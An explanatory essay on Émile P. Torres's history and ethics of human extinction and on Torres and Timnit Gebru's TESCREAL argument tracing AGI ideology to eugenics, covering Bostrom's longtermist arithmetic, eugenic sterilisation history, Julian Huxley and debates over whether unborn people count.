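# Émile P. Torres on the ethics of human extinction and the comparison of AGI ideology with eugenics

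## Who are Torres and Gebru, and what do longtermism and eugenics mean?

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and historian of ideas who studies how people came to think human extinction was possible and whether it would be bad. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems harm particular groups of people. Together they have written about the thinkers and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broad abilities at or above the human level. They trace that ambition to eugenics, the movement to improve human populations by controlling who has children.

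Torres set out the work on extinction in a 542-page book, *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation*. Routledge published it in July 2023 with a 2024 copyright date, so citations give either year. It shares its title with Torres's doctoral thesis at Leibniz University Hannover. The first half is a history of "existential moods", Torres's term for a period's prevailing outlook on whether and how humanity could die out. The second half is about "existential ethics", the study of whether extinction would be right or wrong to bring about, and good or bad if it happened.

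Torres and Gebru's joint paper, "The TESCREAL bundle", appeared in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, and the two had been using it in public since 2023. In the abstract, which Gebru's institute reproduces on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the thinking behind much of the pursuit of AGI "is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They also say that the prejudices of the old eugenicists remain widespread among people building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. These claims concern the ancestry of the ideas, present attitudes and the effects of the systems, and any one of them could be true without the others.

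By their own account in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres belonged from 2009 to 2019 to the circle they now criticise, and a 2023 survey ranked them sixth among the most prolific writers on existential risk. They had started out as a sceptic. In an interview published as *TESCREALism* (2023), Torres told the writer R. U. Sirius that their second published paper attacked transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits. They changed their mind mostly out of resignation, because if the technologies were coming anyway, it seemed better to join the transhumanists and help steer. They then wrote two books, *The End* (2016) and *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017), the second of which is an introduction to existential risks. So when Torres describes what longtermists believe, they are partly describing what they used to believe. Their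 account has some value as testimony, but one member's beliefs are weak evidence of how many others held them.

Gebru trained as an engineer, earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford, and co-founded the group Black in AI. With Joy Buolamwini she wrote *Gender Shades* (2018), which showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. In 2020, while co-leading a team on AI ethics at Google, she and five co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of very large language models. Managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She left that December. Google says she resigned, and Gebru says the company fired her. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and in September 2026 she was among the winners of the Right Livelihood Award.

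In a public conversation that the magazine Truthdig hosted and transcribed as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled first hearing the reasoning she would later write about. An acquaintance back from a conference told her that AI was the most important cause in the world. The acquaintance argued that even if the chances of someone building a superintelligence and of it wiping us out were both minute, preventing that would come before everything else, because so many people will live in the future. Gebru thought this ridiculous, but it fairly summarizes an argument with a respectable history in philosophy.

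### Existential risk, longtermism and Bostrom's sum

The argument's best-known author is Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Under the second half of this definition, a civilisation that survived for ever but stagnated would count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom also does not limit "humanity" to *Homo sapiens*. If our descendants changed themselves so much that they became a different species, he would not necessarily count that as a loss, and permanently preventing such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

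Steele (2022) reports in *Longtermism* that the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill coined the term in 2017 for the idea that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". "Strong" longtermism replaces "a key priority" with "the key priority". MacAskill's first definition was the strong one. He weakened it mainly because he expected most people to find the milder idea attractive and the stronger one hard to accept. The milder version has remained in use, and Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) adopt it in *Essays on Longtermism*. Critics of longtermism often have the strong version in mind, so it helps to check which version they are criticizing.

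The strong version draws much of its force from arithmetic. Bostrom begins with a deliberately modest picture, in which nobody leaves Earth and nobody becomes software. Suppose the planet stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That gives 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that some project lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. One percentage point is 10⁻², so the reduction is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. Multiply the lives at stake by the change in probability:

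10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

The project is worth an expected hundred million lives, which is the average across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. On the same figures, a reduction of 0.00008 of a percentage point would be worth eight billion lives, the number of people now on Earth.

Bostrom's estimate rises to 10⁵² lives if future minds run on computers spread through the reachable universe. He gives that estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives, and considers reducing risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. He states the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰, but 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰. A reader pointed this out on a forum for effective altruists, in a post titled *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another confirmed that Bostrom's figure was too low by a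 factor of ten billion. The correct figure favours his argument even more, but the error suggests that intuition is a poor check on numbers this large.

The sum rests on several assumptions, most of which Bostrom states openly. Lives must usually be good, and their value must add up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. A life must also count the same whenever it takes place, and whether or not the person already exists. Many philosophers reject that last condition because they think nobody is wronged or deprived by never having been born. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers dropping this condition and caring only about people who exist or will exist anyway. Sudden extinction would then deprive some six billion people (the population at the time) of about 40 years of life each. This is a terrible loss, but he puts it in the same range as poverty, hunger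 and disease, so preventing it becomes one very important cause among several.

Bostrom adds that if people alive today have even a 1 per cent chance of surviving to benefit from space colonisation, their own stake in it is enormous too, and they have a reason to want the technology soon. Someone who adds up all future lives has no such reason to hurry, because he estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

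The assumption about future numbers is questionable. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates of this kind are inflated. At a billion lives per century, humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to reach 10¹⁶ lives. Yet Bostrom reports 10 to 20 per cent as a fairly typical estimate of existential risk for this century. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average, which is 10¹⁰ lives. Lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then be worth around a hundred lives, not a hundred million. The value reaches a hundred million only if the risk falls to almost nothing fairly soon and stays there. Bostrom's multiplication is correct if he means the total risk over the whole billion years, but then even a tiny reduction is a large achievement, because it has to hold against every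 later danger as well.

The sum also gives a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10⁵⁰ lives the same value as the certainty of saving 10³⁰. Anyone who accepts this rule will give up any ordinary good, however large and certain, for even a tiny chance of a large enough benefit. No one can measure a 10⁻²⁰ change in the risk of extinction, or tell whether a given project has raised or lowered the risk by that much. Bostrom's conclusion is more guarded than the arithmetic. He writes that "one might" argue in this way, and recommends reducing existential risk as a rule of thumb for impersonal altruism, while granting that there are other moral ends. Not all longtermists accept this rule of thumb. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that, even under strong longtermism, many other interventions rival reducing existential risk in expected value.

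### Eugenics, by the state and by parents

Francis Galton, an English statistician and a cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 and called it "the science of improving stock" (Grenon and Merrick 2014, *Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities*). He believed that intelligence, character and health were largely a matter of heredity and race. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) describes the theory as scientifically wrong and immoral in its fact sheet *Eugenics and Scientific Racism*. Eugenicists treated complex human qualities as though parents passed them on in a simple way.

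Galton mainly wanted the ablest and healthiest people to have more children. Historians call this positive eugenics, where "positive" means only that it aims at more births. Negative eugenics aims to stop people from having children, and Carlson, in *Scientific Origins of Eugenics*, notes that the movements in the United States, Germany and Scandinavia favoured it. One method was to confine people whom officials had judged unfit in institutions that separated the sexes and forbade sexual activity. The most common label for the inmates was "feebleminded". According to *Racialization and Reproduction*, a study of California's programme, doctors typically assigned this label based on an IQ test.

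The other method was surgical sterilisation. Indiana passed the first American law permitting it on eugenic grounds in 1907, and the practice spread after the Supreme Court upheld such laws in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* (Tabery, Novak and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 60,000 people were sterilised across 32 states, and confirms 830 cases in Utah between 1925 and 1974. The most common recorded age in Utah was 15 to 19, and one child was under ten. Nazi Germany forcibly sterilised at least 400,000 people by the NHGRI's count, and it also killed disabled people and then carried out the Holocaust.

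Utah's original sterilisation law required a hereditary defect, but by the 1950s geneticists had largely discredited the scientific case for sterilising people. So in 1961 the legislature dropped that requirement and allowed sterilisation if someone seemed unlikely to make a fit parent and the operation would promote their welfare and society's. The sterilisations continued into the 1970s.

Liberal eugenics is genetic selection or enhancement that individuals or parents choose for themselves, with no state imposing it. The standard examples are parents who screen embryos for a disease, or who might one day screen them for intelligence. This clearly differs from Utah if the choice is really free, but some doubt that it would be. The NHGRI records a worry that prenatal screening could create social pressure to end pregnancies when the fetus has a raised risk of Down syndrome. Torres goes further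 and thinks a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. But they told Sirius that altering inherited genes to prevent terrible diseases could be permissible in some circumstances, and that their main fear is that it opens the door to enhancement.

Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics slightly differently, into two waves. The first worked by changing who reproduced over many generations. The second began with genetic engineering in the 1970s and works by altering individuals directly. Torres told the Truthdig audience that the waves differ mainly in method. Liberal eugenics, by contrast, differs from the old kind in who decides, so a government that ordered parents to edit their embryos would be using second-wave methods but not practicing liberal eugenics.

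### The seven movements

Torres explained at the same event that the acronym started as a drafting convenience, because the authors kept getting stuck on introducing people. Bostrom, for instance, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, anticipated the singularity, was close to a leading cosmist, had ties to the rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped found longtermism. Listing such affiliations for every person was unmanageable, so the authors shortened them to a single word. The letters stand for the following.

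- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits and perhaps become "posthuman"; the biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, and Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a critique of the acronym, gives indefinitely long lives and a sense of echolocation as examples of what its followers hope for.
- Extropianism, which Max More promoted through his Extropy Institute in the early 1990s, was the first organised transhumanist movement, and looked forward to open-ended growth in human intelligence, lifespan and freedom.
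- Singularitarianism is the belief that technological change will reach a point, the singularity, at which machines surpass us and the future becomes impossible to foresee, an idea that the novelist Vernor Vinge set out in a 1993 essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity".
- Cosmism, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel laid out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), adds to transhumanism the hope of spreading through space and re-engineering the universe itself; it borrows its name from a Russian movement of the nineteenth century.
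- Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on the website LessWrong, whose members try to reason better by correcting their own biases, and not the older philosophical school of Descartes and Leibniz.
- Effective altruism is the movement, which MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord helped to found, that uses evidence and reason to work out how individuals can do the most good.
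- Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is its best-known popular statement.

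## How does Human Extinction explain the history and ethics of our dying out?

Longtermists regard human extinction as one of the worst things that could happen. Two centuries ago, almost nobody in the West thought it was possible, and the first half of *Human Extinction* is Torres's account of how that changed.

In Torres's view, people could take human extinction seriously only once they had stopped believing that something guaranteed humanity's survival and had learned of a credible way for everyone to die (a "kill mechanism"). Either change alone has little effect. Torres compares extinction without a kill mechanism to unicorns, since no law of biology forbids a horned horse, but nobody expects to ride one. Torres summarises the history in Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023) as four ruptures in Western thinking about extinction, three of them in the past 80 years, which separate five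 existential moods.

### The five moods

From antiquity until the mid-nineteenth century, the prevailing mood was that humanity is indestructible. Some Greeks shared it even though they expected everyone to die, because they thought humanity would always return. Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, knew of marine fossils on Malta and Paros, and inferred that the Earth alternates between wet phases, which kill all human beings, and dry phases, in which they come back. Empedocles and the Stoics had similar theories. Torres calls this extinction in the "weak" sense, because it is temporary, and dates the idea of "strong", permanent extinction to the nineteenth century.

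Christianity made even temporary extinction very hard to imagine. *The Naked Apocalypse* (2025), on the blog Collapse of Industrial Civilization, picks out three beliefs from Torres's account. The first was the Great Chain of Being, a hierarchy containing every possible kind of thing. Because God is perfect, his creation is complete, so no link in the chain, including humanity, can ever go missing. The second was that each human being is immortal. If humanity is simply all the humans, then humanity is immortal too, and Torres says that asking whether it could die out would have been like asking whether circles can have corners. The third was that history ends in judgement, with the good rewarded and the wicked punished, which requires humanity to survive the end of the world.

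The argument from immortality works only if a soul in heaven is still human. When Torres advertised a survey about extinction on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, in *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a reader objected that "human" is a biological category, so eternal life might well be the end of humanity. Torres answered that, on the standard Christian account, resurrected people with their new bodies remain fundamentally human. This is a good answer for the history, where only what believers thought matters.

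Belief in the Great Chain collapsed first, in the early 1800s, when the French naturalist Georges Cuvier and others established that species had died out. Christian belief then declined among the educated classes, and at about the same time, in the 1850s, physicists worked out the second law of thermodynamics. Heat spreads from hot things to cold ones until no temperature difference remains to drive anything, so the Sun must eventually burn out and the Earth freeze. Writers had already imagined the end of humanity. In an Edgar Allan Poe story, for instance, a comet strips the nitrogen from the air, leaving so much oxygen that the planet burns. But few people took such stories seriously, whereas the second law was established physics. In the new mood, extinction was certain but remote, tens of millions of years away by the estimates of the time.

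Torres argues that this mood outlasted Hiroshima. For about a decade people thought of atomic bombs as a danger to cities, or at worst to civilisation. Torres dates the change to the mid-1950s and gives two causes. One was the development of hydrogen bombs, the largest of which was more than three thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The other was Castle Bravo, an American test in the Marshall Islands in 1954. It released 2.5 times the expected energy, and observers detected its fallout in North America, India, Europe and Australia. If one bomb could do that, a war might poison the whole Earth. In December 1954 Bertrand Russell warned some eight million radio listeners of "universal death", and in 1959 the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan coined the word "omnicide". Over the next decades scientists added pesticides, overpopulation, engineered germs and nuclear winter to the list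 of ways we might kill ourselves.

Until about 1980, nature seemed to pose no near-term threat to humanity, because geologists had believed since the mid-nineteenth century that natural disasters are always local. Then a team of scientists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of iridium, an element rare in the Earth's crust, found at sites around the world. Palaeontologists wanted to know where the crater was. A graduate student identified it ten years later near Chicxulub in Mexico, and most of the doubters accepted the theory. Torres's fourth mood is the belief that nature could kill us too, since a global catastrophe could happen again.

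Torres attributes the present mood, that the worst is yet to come, to several threats arriving together rather than to a single discovery. These threats include climate change, biotechnology and AI. Torres also attributes the mood to the rise of longtermism, whose proponents Torres criticises. Torres says that Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction at about one in six, the odds of losing a round of Russian roulette. But Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe this century, including those that people survive, so his figure for extinction cannot be higher and is presumably lower.

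Torres's sequence of moods seems to me persuasive when read as a history of secular, educated opinion. For today, Torres can cite polls, including one in which 55 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very worried that AGI could threaten the human race. For 1850 and 1955, the evidence is mostly what scientists, philosophers and novelists wrote. Torres says that secularisation reached the general public only in the 1960s, so a century of "cosmic doom" must have been largely confined to the educated. Many people still hold the beliefs that once ruled extinction out. Another reader on Daily Nous objected that humanity's end is not nearly certain, because one of the Abrahamic religions may be true.

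### Moynihan's earlier dates

The British historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan had told much of the same story in *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020), but he begins it a century earlier. In Futures Podcast's *Humanity’s Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, he says that people have worried about natural disasters ending humanity since about 1750. He finds a few early speculations about humans causing their own extinction, and says the idea gained momentum around 1900 and especially after the First World War.

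Moynihan also identifies a different main obstacle, the old principle of plenitude, which holds that every genuine possibility comes about sooner or later. On this view, humanity would return if it died out, so its disappearance would not matter very much. The Great Chain of Being rests on a version of the same principle, so he and Torres are closer here than they may look. Fossils counted against this idea, and the new sciences of population and probability let people think of humanity as a single thing that could be at risk. Enlightenment philosophers added that we create value and that it is not part of the structure of the universe, so it would disappear with us. Moynihan, who follows Kant here, regards the discovery of extinction as an achievement of reason that brings a duty to survive, while Torres describes it as a series of traumas.

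Moynihan's best single piece of evidence against the later dating is a passage in the Marquis de Sade's novel *Juliette*, published in the 1790s: "nothing would be more desirable than the total extinction of humankind". In *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*, Moynihan calls this the first explicit statement of its kind, some two decades before Schopenhauer. So at least one person could conceive of extinction, and even recommend it, half a century before the second law of thermodynamics was formulated. But Sade was a militant atheist, as Torres's theory would predict of anyone who had the idea so early, and one novelist's view does not establish a prevailing mood. If Moynihan is right that there was a general worry about natural extinction from 1750 onwards, that is harder for Torres to explain.

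Torres's date for the nuclear mood has a similar difficulty. Torres writes that before Castle Bravo almost no one worried about near-term self-extinction. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's book, quotes the biologist Julian Huxley warning in the 1930s that without eugenics "humanity will gradually destroy itself". This may be consistent with Torres's claim, since Huxley was thinking of slow biological decline rather than near-term extinction. Still, the idea that humans might end their own species was circulating well before the bomb.

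Harper mainly criticises Moynihan for leaving out the eugenics of the thinkers he discusses. Several of them were eugenicists, yet the word "eugenics" never appears in *X-Risk*, and Harper considers the omission deliberate. He also thinks Moynihan shares the technological optimism of the billionaires he criticises. Harper gives Darwin a much larger part than Torres does, arguing that *On the Origin of Species* (1859) made extinction seem ordinary and slow, and so a danger that people might foresee and plan against. Harper also criticises Torres. In one article, Torres wrote that Bostrom's philosophy contains all the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe, and Harper calls that article "rather hyperbolic".

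Timothy Sweet reviewed Torres's book in May 2024, and Mantella (2026) builds on it in an article about why people so often treat extinction as the ultimate evil. In endorsements on the publisher's page, the astronomer Martin Rees calls the book a comprehensive survey and critique, and Spencer Weart, a historian of nuclear fear, calls it "admirably thorough". In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) argues that the reasoning in a recent article by Torres on extinction by superintelligence needs correcting at several points, and lists "bundle of fallacies" as a keyword.

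### Going extinct and being extinct

The ethical half of the book rests on a distinction between the process of dying out and the condition that follows. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls these Going Extinct and Being Extinct. Two people would probably agree that it would be bad if a pandemic killed everyone. One may mean only that eight billion people would suffer and die early, while the other may also mean that nobody would come after them. They disagree about whether Being Extinct is bad in itself.

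Two people discussing extinction need to mean the same thing by the word, and often they don't. In the exchange on Daily Nous, Torres defines "terminal" extinction as the population falling to zero and staying there forever, with no successors. If *Homo sapiens* instead turned into a posthuman species, or gave way to machines (a prospect that has occupied much of Torres's later writing), philosophers who use "humanity" as broadly as Bostrom does would say that humanity had survived. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, also finds no clear agreement among philosophers on what "humanity" means. What follows concerns terminal extinction.

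On the equivalence view, extinction is bad or wrong only to the extent that the way it happens is bad or wrong. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defended a version of this view in 2017, arguing that causing extinction is wrong because of the pain, early death and distress of people who actually exist. The blog essay illustrates the view with a painless, instantaneous end, but this is a poor test because a painless death still takes away the years a person would have had. A better test is a world in which everybody freely decides not to have children. An equivalence theorist would see nothing wrong with that unless the last people suffered from it, as they might with nobody younger to look after them.

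Further-loss views give additional reasons why extinction would be bad. Mantella's list of arguments in Torres's book includes the additional loss itself, humanity's unfinished business and our significance in the cosmos. Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher, stressed the happiness that future people would enjoy and the progress they might make in science, art and morality. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell called the death of the species a "second death" beyond the deaths of individuals, because it prevents all future generations from existing. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, thought that we have a duty to ensure that human beings exist, because without them nobody could be responsible for anything. His argument does not rely on adding up happiness, so someone can hold a further-loss view without being a longtermist or anything like one.

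In his best-known argument, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asks whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99 per cent war or between the two wars. Torres cites psychological research from 2019 showing that most people choose the first. If we count only deaths, they are clearly right. With eight billion people alive, the 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds only another 80 million.

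Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. The 80 million survivors of the 99 per cent war could rebuild, and their descendants could go on for a very long time. Torres uses the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasts another ten million years. Counting those lives, the step from the 99 per cent war to total extinction is about 63,000 times as bad as the step from peace to the 99 per cent war. On this account, badness rises with the number of deaths and jumps at the last one, whereas on the equivalence view it stops rising there.

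This assumes that the survivors recover. Suppose they do so with probability *r*, and otherwise die out soon after the war. Suppose also that peace would secure the whole 500 trillion, and that a life lost counts the same whether it ends early or never begins. The two steps then cost:

Peace to the 99 per cent war: 7.92 billion + (1 − *r*) × 500 trillion

The 99 per cent war to extinction: 0.08 billion + *r* × 500 trillion

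The step to extinction is the larger one only if *r*, the chance that the survivors recover, exceeds a threshold slightly above one half. Someone who values future people exactly as Parfit did, but doubts that 80 million survivors of a nuclear war would recover, should agree with the majority. Torres's explanation, which may be right, is that the majority are thinking only of the immediate deaths.

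Parfit's comparison is also complicated by the different numbers of people his two wars kill. Torres removes this difference by imagining two worlds, one of eleven billion people and one of ten billion, in which a disaster kills ten billion. A billion people survive in the larger world and nobody does in the smaller. If the deaths are equally painful and equally early, the equivalence theorist must say that the two disasters are equally bad, whereas on a further-loss view the smaller world has lost something more. I suspect most people are somewhat inclined towards the further-loss answer. But the worlds also differ in other ways. The survivors in the larger world have ten billion dead to mourn, and the last people in the smaller one may die knowing that they are the last, so an equivalence theorist can find differences between the worlds without mentioning the future.

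The choice matters in practice because Bostrom's calculation depends on the last death being much worse than those before it. But Torres goes too far in saying that, on this view, a patient's care matters only to the extent that it advances humanity's long-term potential. A theory that adds up lives counts the patient's life in full, but the problem is that future lives can outweigh it.

Pro-extinctionists think that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Some are radical environmentalists, and others believe that life is not worth living. The most careful is probably the South African philosopher David Benatar, whose argument in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. Pain is bad and pleasure is good, but the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.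 A person who never exists therefore avoids every pain and is deprived of nothing, so coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar wants humanity to die out by no longer having children, and does not conclude that anyone should kill anyone.

### Do people who never exist count?

Torres's own position, which draws on several of these camps, is that extinction would be very bad in most circumstances, although the outcome might, on balance, be good. The first claim is about Going Extinct, since nearly every likely route to extinction involves death and misery on an unprecedented scale. The claim that the outcome might be good is about Being Extinct, and it is tentative. The word "good" is also ambiguous here. When Torres's survey asked whether a world without humanity would be good, one respondent wanted to know whether this meant good in itself or better than a world with us in it, and another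 thought that anyone who answered such questions confidently had not thought about them.

A pure equivalence view does not support the second part of Torres's position, that an empty world would be good on balance. If nobody is deprived of the happiness that never comes, it seems that nobody is spared the suffering either, so an empty world is neither good nor bad for us. Torres therefore needs either something like Benatar's asymmetry or a belief that the future would hold more suffering than happiness. That belief is a forecast, and by relying on it Torres would concede to the longtermists that future lives belong in the sum and disagree with them only about the total.

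Longtermists reply that creating good lives has value. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and too soon. With extinction, nobody survives them, and one explanation of why this matters is that there will be fewer flourishing lives. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, asks whether preventing extinction is like saving the 8 billion people alive now, the 80 billion who will live over the next ten generations, or the 625 quadrillion who, on one estimate, could ever be born.

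William MacAskill defends the value of new lives in *What We Owe the Future*. His strongest argument, which he takes from the philosopher John Broome, does not depend on large numbers. It concerns a couple who can have no child, have one now who will live happily apart from bad migraines, or wait a few months and have a different child who will be just as happy and free of migraines. If adding a happy person to the world is neutral, meaning that the world is exactly as good with them as without them, then having no child is exactly as good as having either child. It follows that having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having the healthy one. But having the healthy child is plainly better, so adding a happy person cannot be neutral in this sense.

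Torres can answer that "neutral" need not mean "exactly as good". Perhaps a world with an extra person and a world without them cannot be ranked, much as one might be unable to rank a career in music against one in medicine. Having no child then cannot be ranked against having either child, but this implies nothing about how the children compare with each other, so having the healthy one can still be better. This blocks the argument, but Broome noticed that it creates another problem. If adding people makes outcomes impossible to rank, then a policy that harms existing people and also adds many happy people may no longer be worse than doing nothing, so the added people can cancel out a real harm even though they were not supposed to count.

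Another of MacAskill's arguments is harder for Torres to answer. Almost everyone agrees that it is bad to create a person whose whole life will be agony, even though that person could not have been better off otherwise. If misery counts against creating a life, it is odd that happiness should count for nothing in favour of it. Torres could reply that suffering has a claim on us that happiness lacks, because a child in agony has a complaint, whereas nobody exists to complain when a happy child is never conceived. Many people find that intuitive. But the reply makes Being Extinct look better than most of us would expect, because every future with people in it includes some who have a complaint, and an empty world includes none.

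## Does the pursuit of AGI descend from eugenics, and would that discredit it?

*Human Extinction* is about whether humanity should continue to exist. In "The TESCREAL bundle", Gebru and Torres discuss people who hope that something better will replace humanity, and examine where that hope came from. They claim that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics, because eugenicists developed transhumanism and transhumanists then set out to build AGI. They also claim that the old eugenicists and the people building AGI share the aim of improving the human stock or surpassing it. Finally, they claim that the two groups have similar attitudes, since both rank people by intelligence and show much the same racism and contempt for disabled people.

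Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected an indirect link between AGI and eugenics and was surprised to find a direct one. While working on the paper, she read what she called the first book on AGI, published in 2007 by Ben Goertzel and a collaborator, and found that they wanted "transhuman AGI". Torres traced the link back to some early eugenicists, who had set out to perfect the human stock and then asked why they should not go on to create a superior, posthuman species. The transhumanists of the late 1980s and early 1990s took up this goal and hoped to reach it with genetic engineering and other new technologies.

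### Julian Huxley and the word "transhumanism"

The link between eugenics and transhumanism depends heavily on Julian Huxley, a British biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, by the Swedish historian of ideas Dunér (2025), is the fullest account of his part in it. Huxley became a Fellow of the Eugenics Society in 1925, joined its council in 1931, and served as vice-president from 1937 to 1944 and president from 1959 to 1962. In the 1920s he supported segregating and sterilising people whom doctors called feebleminded. In 1929 he helped plan a sterilisation clinic at a London hospital, but the plan failed because of doubts about its legality. Two years later he and H. G. Wells wrote that "unteachables" could be "bribed or otherwise persuaded" to accept sterilisation.

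Huxley also criticised other eugenicists. By 1936 he was arguing that poor people were shorter because of how they lived, not their genes, and that most supposed racial traits were national and cultural. He wanted better food, schooling and living conditions for everyone. The historian Marianne Sommer concludes that, for Huxley, eugenics had by then become mostly a project for the future. Dunér thinks this understates Huxley's commitment to eugenics. Huxley wanted equal conditions partly because they would expose the genetic differences between individuals, which could then guide a properly scientific eugenics. As late as 1962 he wanted to discourage people he considered genetically defective from having children.

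Dunér found the word "transhumanism" in a private note by Huxley dated 11 February 1951, in which Huxley says he got the idea from "transhuman" in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*. Huxley used the word publicly in a lecture in Washington that April and made it the title of an essay in 1957. Many writers, including Bostrom and at times Torres, have wrongly said that he introduced it in his 1927 book *Religion Without Revelation*, probably because a revised edition of that book also came out in 1957. Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak had already corrected the date in 2015, and the French article *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) agrees with them. A French engineer, Jean Coutrot, had written of *transhumanisme* before Huxley, in 1937, though he meant a union of different humanisms and had no interest in evolution.

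The correction moves the word from 1927, when sterilisation laws were at their height, to 1951, by which time the Nazis had made such laws notorious. This matters less than it may seem to, because Dunér shows that Huxley had worked out most of the ideas long before he named them. Globaia, which publishes an online digest of Gebru and Torres's paper, makes a similar mistake in saying that he developed transhumanism while president of the Eugenics Society. The essay came out two years before he took office, though by then he had been a leading member for decades.

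Scholars disagree about what Huxley meant by "transhumanism". *Transhumanism* begins with the idea that the universe is becoming conscious of itself through human beings, and goes on to describe "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Some scholars therefore read him as hoping for social and cultural progress, not the redesigned bodies that later transhumanists wanted. Dunér reads him as also wanting biological enhancement, and at times imagining superhumans or even a new species.

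### From Huxley to the modern transhumanists

Prominent transhumanists deny that they got much from Huxley. Max More says Huxley never developed his view into a philosophical position, and Natasha Vita-More calls the supposed connection a misconception. The historian Elise Bohan, relying partly on them, calls it an error. Several historians of eugenics see more continuity. Paul Weindling treats Huxley as a bridge between the old eugenics and a newer kind based on molecular biology. Alison Bashford thinks the only real difference between Huxley's project and today's transhumanism is the place of the individual, because Huxley was trying to improve a species and his successors want to improve themselves.

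These historians also disagree about what happened to eugenics as a whole. Daniel Kevles argues that the Nazis largely discredited it as a social programme. Bashford and Diane Paul argue that milder versions survived the war, and that people who remember only the Nazis misunderstand what eugenics had been. Eugenics attracted conservatives, liberals, socialists and Marxists. Sidney Webb, a leader of the Fabian socialists, thought that no consistent eugenicist could believe in laissez-faire: "He must interfere, interfere, interfere!" In a 1935 book, Hermann Muller, an American geneticist who moved to the Soviet Union, complained that race and class prejudice had hopelessly perverted the movement, and proposed a eugenic programme of his own.

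This work is evidence about Gebru and Torres's argument rather than a reply to it, since Bashford, Weindling, Kevles and Paul published years before them and Dunér mostly leaves AI outside her scope. On the whole it supports the first step of the argument. Huxley, a committed eugenicist, did popularise transhumanism, and he thought of it as a continuation of his earlier work. The next step is weaker. Dunér credits Huxley with helping to shape later futurists' thinking, but she doubts that he founded their movement and agrees with another historian that the same trends would probably have continued if he had never coined the word. Huxley also never imagined a posthuman future without living bodies. Arthur C. Clarke did, writing in 1962 that "the tool we have invented is our successor", and the hope of replacing people with machines looks more like Clarke's idea than Huxley's.

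### Does the ancestry matter?

The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Against TESCREALISM* that even if the pursuit of AGI does descend from eugenics, this would prove nothing against it. If eugenics passes from one movement to the next whenever they mix, he says, then a man whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist must be one too. He adds that the American philosopher John Rawls supported eugenics, yet nobody rejects his theory of justice for that reason. Judging an idea by its origin is the genetic fallacy.

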